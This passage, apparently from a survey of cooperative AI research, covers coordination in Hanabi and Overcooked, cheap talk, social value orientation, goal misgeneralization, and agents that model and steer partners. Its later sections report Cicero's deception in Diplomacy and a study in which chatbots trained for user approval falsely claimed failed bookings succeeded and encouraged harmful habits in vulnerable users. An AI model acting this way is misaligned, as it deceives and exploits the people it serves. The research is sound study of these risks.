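| Clone of the open games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Human proxies themselves* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data, came first in the two-player games. An agent trained with a clone built from the full human dataset scored 22.59, so human data does help when there is enough of it. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model with no special training for Hanabi, lost all its lives in at least half of its two-player games but beat every other baseline with three players. It played only 100 games in each version, and the organisers had no three-player Off-Belief agent to compare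 it with.

The proxies are models of one community with shared conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues left testing them with real people to future work.

### Newer language models

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (January 2026), Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tested 17 language models on Hanabi, with each model playing alongside copies of itself. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points under a rule that lets teams keep their points when they run out of lives.

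By November, models did much better by writing a program to play for them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the program, tests it with a copy of itself and revises it for up to two hours. Claude Fable 5.1's program scored 19.34 with the challenge's two-player proxies. Off-Belief Learning scored 19.70 in the same tests, somewhat below its 2025 result.

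The gap between the two was much larger with the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-built program that follows the basic H-group conventions. Off-Belief Learning scored 5.19, while Fable's program scored 14.87, or 20.25 when Fable could read a description of the conventions. Chirra and colleagues then trained a neural network in self-play while encouraging it to match the moves of a convention-following program written by GPT-6 Astra. This hybrid had the highest scores in the study, 21.75 with the proxies and 21.97 with the bot. An agent can thus learn human conventions by reading about them, without training alongside people, although all the partners in these tests were bots.

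Language models can also invent private conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several models the cat-and-dog game. In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". Each had reasoned that its choice was the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed. The models consistently removed the barrier when the researchers gave them all the same short statement of coordination principles. Newer models are not reliably better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

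### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that can join unfamiliar teammates who share its goal. Peter Stone, Gal Kaminka and colleagues posed it as a challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). They proposed testing an agent by substituting it for one member of a team and measuring how well the team then performs. Research on zero-shot coordination often assumes that the partner's designers also prepared it to work with strangers, but ad hoc teamwork allows any kind of teammate, so the agent usually has to learn about its teammates as it plays.

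A common method is type inference, in which the agent starts with a list of teammate types and a good response to each, then works out during the game which type it is playing with. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, built such an agent for a harder version of Overcooked, in which orders expire and dishes can burn. They recorded games between many artificial players, clustered the styles of play and trained the agent to respond to each cluster.

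During a game, the agent gives each cluster c a weight w_c. When the partner takes action a, the weights change according to

$$w_c\leftarrow\frac{w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta}}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(a)^{\eta}}$$

where p_c(a) is the probability of that action for a partner of type c, and η controls how fast the agent learns. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two equally likely types, and the partner picks up a plate, which the first type would do 60% of the time and the second 10%. The weight on the first type rises from 50% to 86%. The agent then moves a small share of the weight back to all types equally, so that it can change its mind if the partner changes strategy. A version without this step failed to adjust when the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game.

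Li and colleagues recruited 119 people, each of whom played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA, the generated-partner method described earlier, or with an agent trained directly with a population. The new agent also did best overall in tests with artificial partners. The exception was a kitchen with a rigid division of labour, where it scored 28 and the population-trained agent scored 70.

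The types on the list are ways of playing for the same team. Some of the artificial players had earned bonuses for certain chores, such as boiling rice or washing dishes, so they had preferences of a sort. The agent's reward was still the team's score, and it used those preferences only to predict who would do what.

Stone and colleagues' challenge has the same limit, because it scores the team as a whole and no teammate can gain at the agent's expense. Most later work keeps this assumption. An agent built this way has no type for a partner with a different goal. If it met one, it would choose the closest type on its list and keep treating the partner as a teammate with an odd style.

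### Why the hints are honest

The shared goal also explains why Hanabi players can trust one another's hints. The rules require hints to be literally true, so Ann can't call a blue card red, but a hint can still imply something false. Players sometimes mislead each other this way, as in the finesse, though they have no reason to unless it helps the team.

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check. The light in the cat-and-dog game is an example. Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed that "on" means "dog", but Ann now earns 10 points whenever Ben guesses "dog", whatever the animal is. She will switch the light on every time, and Ben will ignore it if he knows how she earns points.

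Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens between these extremes in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their standard example, a sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender gives a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action y. The receiver wants y to equal θ and the sender wants it to equal θ + b, so b measures how far their interests diverge:

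$$U_{\text{receiver}}=-(y-\theta)^2,\qquad U_{\text{sender}}=-(y-\theta-b)^2$$

If b is 0, the sender can report θ exactly and the receiver can believe it. If b is 0.1, exact reports no longer work, because a sender who knew that θ was 0.5 would report 0.6, and the receiver would learn to discount such reports. The most the sender can credibly reveal is whether θ is below or above 0.3. The receiver then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A sender with θ at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, halfway between the two, so has no preference between the messages. Senders with a lower θ prefer to say "below" and those with a higher θ prefer "above", so they all do best by telling the truth.

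In general, the sender can credibly distinguish N ranges only if

$$2N(N-1)b<1$$

Seven ranges are possible when b is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, the receiver can learn nothing from the message.

The sender is equally self-interested in all these cases. It reports the exact truth when b = 0 because it gains nothing by doing otherwise, and it becomes vaguer as b grows. Hanabi keeps b at 0 throughout training and testing, so an agent that doesn't care about the truth would give the same trustworthy hints as an honest one.

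A Hanabi hint isn't pure cheap talk, since it uses up a token and its literal content is always true. The argument applies to what the hint implies, which no rule enforces. Crawford and Sobel's model also covers only a single exchange. A self-interested sender may stay truthful even when b is large if it will meet the receiver again, or if the receiver can check the message later and punish a lie. It would be better evidence of an honest disposition if an agent told the truth against its own interest to someone who could not check the message and whom it would never meet again.

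## Can a shared score teach an agent to care about its partner?

In a game with a single shared score, it is hard to tell whether an agent cares about its partner. An agent that values its partner's success and an agent that values only its own will both try to maximize the score, so they choose the same moves.

To make this precise, suppose an agent tries to maximise

$$U=r_{\text{self}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{partner}}$$

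where r_self is the agent's own payoff, r_partner is its partner's, and α is the weight it puts on the partner's payoff. A selfish agent has an α of 0 and an agent with equal regard for both players has an α of 1. A spiteful agent has a negative α, so it gains when its partner loses. In a common-payoff game both payoffs equal the shared score R, and the formula becomes

$$U=R+\alpha R=(1+\alpha)R$$

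As long as α is above −1, the agent multiplies every score by the same positive number, which can't change their order. All such agents therefore rank policies the same way, from highest expected score to lowest.

Suppose one way of playing delivers six soups, for 120 points, and another delivers five, for 100. The selfish agent values them at 120 and 100, and the agent with equal regard values them at 240 and 200. A mildly spiteful agent with an α of −0.5 dislikes its partner's points half as much as it likes its own, so it values them at 60 and 50. All three prefer to deliver six soups. An agent with an α of −1 would be indifferent to the score, and one with a lower α would try to reduce it. Good teamwork is therefore evidence that an agent's α is above −1, but it doesn't narrow the value any further. Testing the agent in more games or kitchens, or with more partners, doesn't help, because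 both players always receive the same payoff.

The multiplier 1 + α is only an effect of notation and doesn't mean that a caring agent tries harder. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses weights that add up to one, so a selfish agent puts 1 on its own reward and 0 on its partner's, and a fully prosocial agent puts 0.5 on each. With a shared score, the weighted sum is then always R, however much the agent cares about its partner.

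This is a case of a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two different reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy, and then nobody can tell them apart by watching that policy.

None of this proves that agents trained on a shared score are selfish. Any one of them might have an α of 1, but its training didn't favor that value, and its play isn't evidence for it.

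### Care as an angle

Psychologists study the same quantity in people under the name social value orientation, and usually express it as an angle θ. On a graph with a person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis, θ is the direction in which the person would most like to move. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* is a recent example of the linear version, a 2026 paper that puts one weight on an agent's own reward and another on the rewards of others. If the weights are cos θ and sin θ,

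$$U=\cos\theta\;r_{\text{self}}+\sin\theta\;r_{\text{partner}}$$

For angles between −90° and 90°, dividing by cos θ gives the earlier formula with α = tan θ. A selfish agent is at 0°, and one that weighs both payoffs equally is at 45°. As the angle approaches 90°, α grows without limit and the relative weight on the agent's own payoff approaches zero. An agent at −45°, where α = −1, is indifferent to a shared score.

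Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, measure the angle by asking people to divide money with a stranger in six different ways. In one task, a person keeps any amount x between 50 and 100 and the stranger gets 150 − x. The researchers average the amounts over all six tasks and calculate

$$\theta=\arctan\left(\frac{\bar{A}_{\text{other}}-50}{\bar{A}_{\text{self}}-50}\right)$$

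where the two Ā's are the average amounts for the other person and for oneself. Across this measure and two older ones, about 59% of participants came out as prosocial and 35% as individualistic. The tasks work because the two payoffs can move separately. If both people always received the same amount, nearly everyone would choose the maximum and the researchers would learn nothing.

Defining care differently doesn't get around the problem. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a preferred split of rewards and make it lose utility when the actual split is different:

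$$U_i=r_i-w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}}-\arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)\right|$$

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the others, θ^SVO is the angle the agent prefers, and w controls how much the split matters. When everyone gets the same reward, the ratio is 1 and the actual angle is 45°. An agent that prefers another angle then loses the same amount whatever it does, so the loss gives it no reason to play differently.

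### Games that reveal the difference

A prisoner's dilemma played only once can distinguish these agents. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

If the partner cooperates, the agent's utility is 3 + 3α for cooperating and 5 for defecting. It cooperates only if

$$3+3\alpha>5\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\alpha>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

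If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5α and defecting is worth 1 + α, so the agent cooperates only if

$$5\alpha>1+\alpha\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\alpha>\tfrac{1}{4}$$

The second threshold is lower because the agent gives up 1 point to raise its partner's payoff by 4. With a partner who cooperates, it would give up 2 points to raise the partner's payoff by 3.

| α | θ | Shared-score game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
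|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −26.6° | Maximises the score | Defects | Defects |
| 0 | 0° | Maximises the score | Defects | Defects |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | Maximises the score | Cooperates not at all | Cooperates |
| 1 | 45° | Maximises the score | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The agent with an α of 0.5 takes advantage of a partner who helps it but helps one who doesn't. Its choices depend on the size of the payoffs and take no account of fairness.

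If both players received the team's total, all four agents in the table would look equally cooperative. Each player would get 6 if both cooperated, 5 if one did and 2 if neither did, so even the selfish agent would cooperate every time, with its preferences unchanged. When payoffs are separate, trained agents do behave differently. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) found that in a mixed-motive game, only agents with a 45° orientation learnt to leave coins when taking them would reduce their partner's score.

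The players' interests don't need to conflict much for α to show in an agent's choices. In the Stag Hunt, the game that Peysakhovich and Lerer study, two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Hunting together pays 2 each and foraging always pays 1. Suppose that hunting alone pays 0. The players have separate scores, but both do best when they hunt together. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to hunt too. For an agent with equal regard, 25% is enough, because it also counts what its partner would lose by hunting alone.

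Even in a suitable game, a single choice is weak evidence. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete their measure and then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in what people did. One likely reason is that people's expectations differed. If an agent in the game above thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, it cooperates when

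$$\alpha>\frac{1+p}{4-p}$$

which is about 0.43 when p is one half. An agent with an α of 0.5 would therefore cooperate if it was unsure of its partner and defect if it was confident that the partner would cooperate.

### How repetition hides it again

Suppose the same two players meet again and again, and the partner never forgives. It cooperates until the agent defects once, and then it defects for ever. The agent values each round at δ times the round before, where δ is its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A selfish agent that always cooperates gets 3 points per round. If it defects, it gets 5 points now and 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

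$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ge 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\delta\ge\tfrac{1}{2}$$

With a δ of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14. The selfish agent cooperates in every round, as an agent with equal regard would, so an observer again can't tell them apart.

Something similar seems to happen with people. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) had 278 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7 in 8 chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the version. To make the game more like life, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Afterwards each person divided $6 with a stranger who had no way to respond, a common measure of altruism.

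In the version where cooperating gave the partner only 3 units, self-interested players could do no better than always defect against each other. People who gave more to the stranger also cooperated more in that version. Giving didn't predict cooperation in the other three versions, where self-interest could support it. The positive result comes from only 72 people, but it fits the algebra well, since altruism made a difference only when self-interest wasn't already producing the same behaviour.

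### A cost the score leaves out

So far the score has been the person's entire payoff. If the payoff also includes the person's effort and annoyance, which the score leaves out, training on a shared score can teach an agent to be inconsiderate.

In a hypothetical kitchen, an agent and a person both need to use a narrow passage. The team delivers 10 soups if the agent blocks the person's path and 9 if it lets the person through. The waiting and irritation of being blocked are as bad for the person as losing 2 soups. An agent trained on the score blocks the path because 10 is more than 9. If it also subtracted 2 for the harm to the person, blocking would be worth only 8, so it would give way.

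Training is no longer neutral between the two, because an agent earns one fewer soup each time it gives way, and reinforcement learning therefore makes giving way less likely. If an agent began with some care for the person, training on the score would tend to weaken that care wherever it reduced the number of soups. Carroll and colleagues' clone-trained agent, which insisted on the shorter path when it was carrying a plate, was trained on this kind of reward.

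How much an agent has to care before it gives way depends on whether the soups count once or twice. The formula for U counts them twice, as a benefit to the agent and as a benefit to the person, so blocking is worth 10 + 8α and giving way is worth 9 + 9α. These are equal when α is 1, because the soup the agent gives up exactly offsets the person's net gain, so an agent with equal regard could go either way. If blocking were as bad for the person as losing 3 soups instead of 2, any α above one half would be enough to make the agent give way. If the soups count only once, as a shared goal, blocking is worth 10 − 2α and giving way is worth 9, so an α above one half is enough even when the harm is 2 soups. Counting them once seems more sensible for a kitchen agent, since its points are a training signal and there is little reason to think it benefits from soup.

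### Which of the tied agents does training produce?

Even if agents that care about their partner and agents that don't would score equally well, training may be more likely to produce one kind than the other. Perhaps care is the simpler solution, or the more natural one for a model that has already learnt a lot about people. A language model's training data includes many descriptions of people helping each other, and practice at cooperative games might strengthen that pattern even though the score doesn't require it.

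This is mathematically possible. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. They prove that a training method that could produce any of the optimal agents in such an environment could produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. But in practice, according to Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the outcome depends on the training method's leanings, known as inductive biases, and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

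*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) shows how strong such a leaning can be. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape. Training can therefore produce a quite consistent preference between features it rewards equally, but nobody could have predicted from the agent's training score which feature it would prefer.

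Caring about a partner is probably not the simplest thing for a small agent trained from scratch to learn, because it can deliver soup without representing how the person feels. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals that are easier to learn than the intended one. The case that agents learn to care is stronger for language models, and later experiments test whether their cooperation carries over to new situations.

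Either way, the evidence has to come from behaviour outside the shared-score game. Research on inverse reinforcement learning suggests that such evidence might settle the question. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for one standard kind of agent, behaviour in two suitably different environments is typically enough to identify the agent's reward. Two Overcooked kitchens wouldn't differ in the right way, because the players' payoffs are equal in both. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a procedure for choosing informative environments. However, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* on what past behaviour can reveal about an agent's actions in new settings.

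### When tied goals come apart

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, and illustrates it with another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments. They trained an agent on a video game in which it earned 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

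Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and it was a good partner because following the expert earned points. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it lost points at each wrong sphere and could observe its losses.

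These agents are small, and none of the experiments compared care with self-interest, so the experiments support the argument only by analogy. But they suggest what kind of training would help. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three maze games while varying the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from a substitute. With standard training, agents pursued the substitute in two of the games until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

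In a common-payoff game, no level can reward a caring agent more than a selfish one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by searching for levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, much as GOAT searches for difficult partners in Overcooked. That search can't help here, because a selfish agent that plays well doesn't fall short on any level.

### What people can teach through the score

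Training with varied partners could teach an agent what people want. To do well with many people, it has to adapt to them, and it can learn that some hate being crowded and others like to do the cooking themselves.

The agent does learn some of this, but only as far as the knowledge raises the score. In the kitchen with the narrow passage, suppose that people get annoyed and slow down when blocked, so the team makes 8 soups instead of 10. The agent will learn to give way. If some people get just as annoyed but keep cooking at full speed, the agent will learn to block them and give way only to those who slow down. The people who put up with being blocked are then worse off because the agent has learned to tell who slows down.

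More promisingly, considerate behavior might raise the shared score so often, across so many people and kitchens, that it becomes a general habit, as keeping out of people's way may have for Jha and colleagues' agent. The habit could then benefit people in settings where training never rewarded it. But it would have formed in the same way as the habit of running to the right, and whether it helped in a new setting would depend on whether people there wanted the same thing. For example, an agent that has learned to keep out of people's way might back away from someone trying to hand it a plate.

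## When does modelling a partner become manipulating one?

An agent that gives way only to people who slow down when blocked needs a way to recognise them. Its designers don't have to build this ability in. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents on little more than the shared score, and the agents' memory still came to contain information about the partner.

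### Where partner models come from

The agents were small recurrent neural networks. At every timestep, such a network combines its new observation o_t with a list of numbers left over from the timestep before, which serves as its memory:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},o_t)$$

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' agent, these had no extra prediction task to encourage them to keep track of their partners.

Each partner was a program with two jobs, filling pots and serving soup, and it was faster at one than the other because it waited fewer timesteps between actions. The waits came from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 during training and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 during testing, so the agent met new combinations. The agent couldn't observe the waits directly, but it had an extra action that chose the partner's job, and the partner always switched to that job.

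Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others. One had no memory. Another had memory but trained with a single unchanging partner. The last had memory and trained with the full range of partners, but couldn't choose the partners' jobs.

Across five kitchens, the main agent delivered more soup than the memoryless agent and the single-partner agent, and it was better at giving partners the job they were faster at. The researchers then tried to read the partner's speeds from the agents' memory with linear probes, simple classifiers that use only a weighted sum of the numbers in that memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game but improved as it went on. They were most accurate for the main agent and least accurate for the agent that had met every kind of partner but couldn't direct them. They were more accurate even for the agent that had trained with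 only one partner.

The agent learnt most about its partners when it could use the information to decide what they did, so variety alone was not enough. When the researchers swapped its partner mid-game for one with the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered.

They also trained "blind" agents that could see only their own square and what they were holding. In this version, the partners differed in how often they acted at random. The blind agents still delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. These scores show that the agents adapted, but the scores are less direct evidence of a partner model than the probes.

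This supports the first half of the skill hypothesis. Cooperative training can lead an agent to model its partner even though nobody asked it to, and the model is richest where the agent has power over its partner. But the probes found only how fast the partner did two jobs, which is much less than knowing what it believes, wants or fears. The agent's influence was also completely open, since it assigned a job and the partner did it for a score they shared. Still, if the agent earned points for keeping the kitchen slow, it could use the same two speeds to assign the partner the job it was worst at.

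### Steering people in the kitchen

An agent can't set a person's job directly, so it has to influence them in other ways. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to influence people using recordings of people playing Overcooked together. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never practises in the game.

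In one kitchen, the researchers doubled the reward for any soup the person delivered. The agent learnt to put a plate on the counter near the person and then leave to fetch ingredients for the next soup. In one game, the person dropped the onion they were carrying and plated the soup.

No recorded player had done this on purpose. The agent worked it out by estimating the value of each action:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

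Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward r plus γ, a number just below 1, times the value of the next state and action. In some recordings, a player picked up a plate by mistake and put it down again. In others, a player noticed a plate nearby and used it to serve soup. From the second kind, the agent learns to assign a high value to states where a plate is within the partner's reach, and the equation then raises the value of putting one there. Researchers call this stitching, because it joins pieces of different recordings into a strategy that none of them contains.

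Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games per agent in each kitchen. The offline agent scored higher than a behaviour clone, a second clone trained on only the ten best recordings, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

#### The blocked onions

In a second experiment, soups made only from tomatoes were worth double. Now the agent did best by discouraging people from fetching onions, which meant it had to know when they were about to. Hong and colleagues therefore had it learn a code, z, for the person's current strategy. An encoder f estimates the code from the recent history h, and a decoder d uses it to predict the next state of the game. The two train together to maximise

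$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(s'\mid s,a,z)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(z\mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\right]$$

The first term is high when the code helps to predict what happens next, which depends partly on what the person is about to do. In the second term, p₀ is the estimate from the previous timestep, so the code doesn't change abruptly without good reason. Nobody has to label or list the strategies. The agent then chooses its actions using both the state of the kitchen and the code.

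The trained agent blocked the person's way to the onions when the person seemed to be heading for them, and went back to its own work when the person turned to the tomatoes. Hong and colleagues wanted the effect to last. If the agent blocks a person often enough, the person may stop trying to get onions even when the way is clear, and the agent can then stop blocking.

With people, this agent scored higher than an agent that had the same history but no separate code. To check whether it was changing people's behaviour, the researchers also paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions, whatever its partner did. All the agents then scored about the same, so the advantage with people must have come mostly from what the people did differently. Hong and colleagues also report that teams earned more in the last 100 timesteps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence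 because every game starts with empty pots. The same ten people took part in both experiments, so the results may not hold for people in general.

#### Are these tactics manipulative?

The plate is a clear case of acceptable influence because it involves no deceit, concealment or exploited weakness. The person can see the plate and is free to ignore it, and using it raises a score they want to raise.

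Blocking the onions is harder to judge. The person can see it happen and the agent sends no false message, so it is closer to coercion than to deceit. But the person can't see why the agent is doing it. If they conclude that the onions are out of reach for the rest of the game, the agent benefits from a false belief, as Ann does in the Hanabi finesse. Ann's defence is that Cem wants the points too, which works here only if the person also wants them. Someone who just wanted to make onion soup would have good reason to object.

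Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword". An agent with information a person lacks can coach them, but one with a wrong model of the person's values will push them towards the wrong thing, and will do more damage the better it is at influencing people. Their example of such harm is recommender systems that get people to waste time on social media, and they suggest that agents need to account properly for their own uncertainty. Their training method can't distinguish a coach from such a recommender, because it finds whatever influence raises the reward.

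#### Paying agents to influence their teammates

In these experiments influence was a by-product of pursuing the score. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, reward it directly. They first train a pool of teams in self-play, and each agent i earns a bonus on top of the score:

$$r^{\text{inf}}_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\big(q(y_j=1\mid o,a_i)-\omega(y_j=1\mid o),\,0\big)$$

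Here n is the number of players, and y_j is 1 if teammate j soon makes the move that is expected to change the kitchen most. The network ω estimates the chance of this from the joint observation o alone, while q estimates it from both o and agent i's action a_i. In a two-player team, an agent receives a reward of 0.4 if its action raises the estimated chance from 30% to 70%, and no reward if its action lowers the chance.

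The bonus depends only on how much the agent changes its teammate's behaviour, so handing over an onion and standing in a doorway earn the same bonus if they change that behaviour equally. Sheng and Paleja point out that such influence may not help the team. When they tried a simpler bonus for handing items over, agents could earn it by passing items back and forth without making soup.

Their next steps therefore tie influence to results. A second network learns to recognise which team in the pool the current play resembles, and the final agent earns a bonus when the play comes to resemble better teams:

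$$Q(h_t)=\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m),\qquad r^{\text{steer}}_t=\max\big(Q(h_{t+\Delta})-Q(h_t),\,0\big)$$

where p_t(m) is the estimated probability that the play so far, h_t, comes from team m, S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ is a short interval.

Thirty people played with the resulting agent, ten of them alone with it and twenty in pairs with it as the third player. The researchers compared it with agents based on MEP and GAMMA in three kitchens for each team size, and it scored significantly higher than both in two of the six settings. With one person, in a kitchen that required a long chain of handovers, it scored 251.4, against 217.0 for MEP and 173.7 for GAMMA. With two people, in a kitchen where players depended on one another for ingredients, it scored 479.1, against 435.1 for MEP and 423.0 for GAMMA. Participants still trusted machine teammates less than human ones.

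Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether training rewards the influence, and here it does, by design. People who want a high score have little reason to complain, but they are protected only by the choice of S(m), the measure of which teams are good. If a games company replaced that measure with playing time, the same method would steer players towards longer sessions.

### Cicero and the uses of deceit

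Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private before submitting their moves. A player can hardly get ahead without allies, but the aim is to win alone, so most alliances end in betrayal. The game is therefore mixed-motive, and players have reasons to lie.

Cicero, an agent Meta introduced in 2022, combined a strategic planner with a language model that wrote messages to fit the planned moves. In an online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Press reports described it as skilled at negotiation and trickery.

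Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested that reputation in two dozen games with people, which took more than 200 hours of human playing time. They asked the people to mark messages they considered lies, and used software to compare what players said with what they did. If a player agrees to an action a_msg and their final orders A_final don't include it, the player has broken a commitment:

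$$BC=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_{\text{msg}}\notin A_{\text{final}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For example, Germany agrees to move into Sweden but attacks England in Norway. The researchers count a suggestion as persuasive if the other player follows it but hadn't already planned to. They asked people for their plans before the players began talking, and took Cicero's plans from its planner.

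Cicero won nearly every game. But it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, and people could reliably tell it was an AI. Its conversation was more transactional, and it did less of the alliance building that top human players rely on.

The researchers also ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Copies sending the most useful kind of message gained an estimated 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that decide the winner, than copies sending random ones, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Copies playing as France gained 2.8 more centres than copies playing as Russia.

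An agent can therefore predict people's moves well enough to beat them without deceiving them much. Cicero was much better at predicting people than at deceiving them, which shows that these are separate abilities. But it wasn't cooperative, since it used its skill to win at other players' expense.

Modelling a partner and manipulating one are also hard to separate in the data. A player may make a promise sincerely, then change plans and not tell the ally. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception because the ally goes on acting on a false belief. By the definition used here, the promise itself wasn't manipulative, but keeping quiet about the change could be. Their measure also leaves out skilled players who mislead others without saying anything untrue. Diplomacy players, however, have chosen a game in which they expect betrayal. They have accepted these methods, though not the other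 player's victory as a goal. The same conduct would be much worse from a financial adviser, whose clients haven't accepted it.

### Chatbots trained for approval

The clearest case of training that produces manipulation comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get a thumbs-up from users, who were played by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers adjusted the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

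In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learnt to say that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel at all. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learnt to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting was unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then gave higher ratings.

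The model had been through safety training, and its behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at first, except in some conversations about harmful choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

The result closest to partner modelling comes from training a chatbot with simulated users in a therapy setting. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit and rewarded the chatbot for giving it, while others rewarded honest advice. The researchers gave the first group background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the second group details suggesting that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learnt to identify them and encourage their habits, while behaving properly with everyone else.

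Even a small group of vulnerable users can affect what a chatbot learns. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement at 1 and honest advice at 0.6, while the rest rate encouragement at 0 and honest advice at 0.8. A chatbot that gives everyone honest advice scores 0.796 on average, one that encourages everyone scores 0.02, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users scores 0.804. The average gain from targeting them is tiny, but it is concentrated in conversations that the chatbot can recognise, where training always favours encouragement.

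This case has the same structure as the kitchen in which an agent learns to block only the people who put up with it, and it resembles the experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues. Both systems picked up a trait of the other party and acted on it without being told to look for it. Their rewards differed. The Overcooked partners are there to make soup, whereas a thumbs-up is only a rough sign that the chatbot has done a user some good. The chatbot's behaviour met every part of the definition of manipulation. It concealed a failed booking from people who wanted a ticket, and exploited the dependence of people who had come for help.

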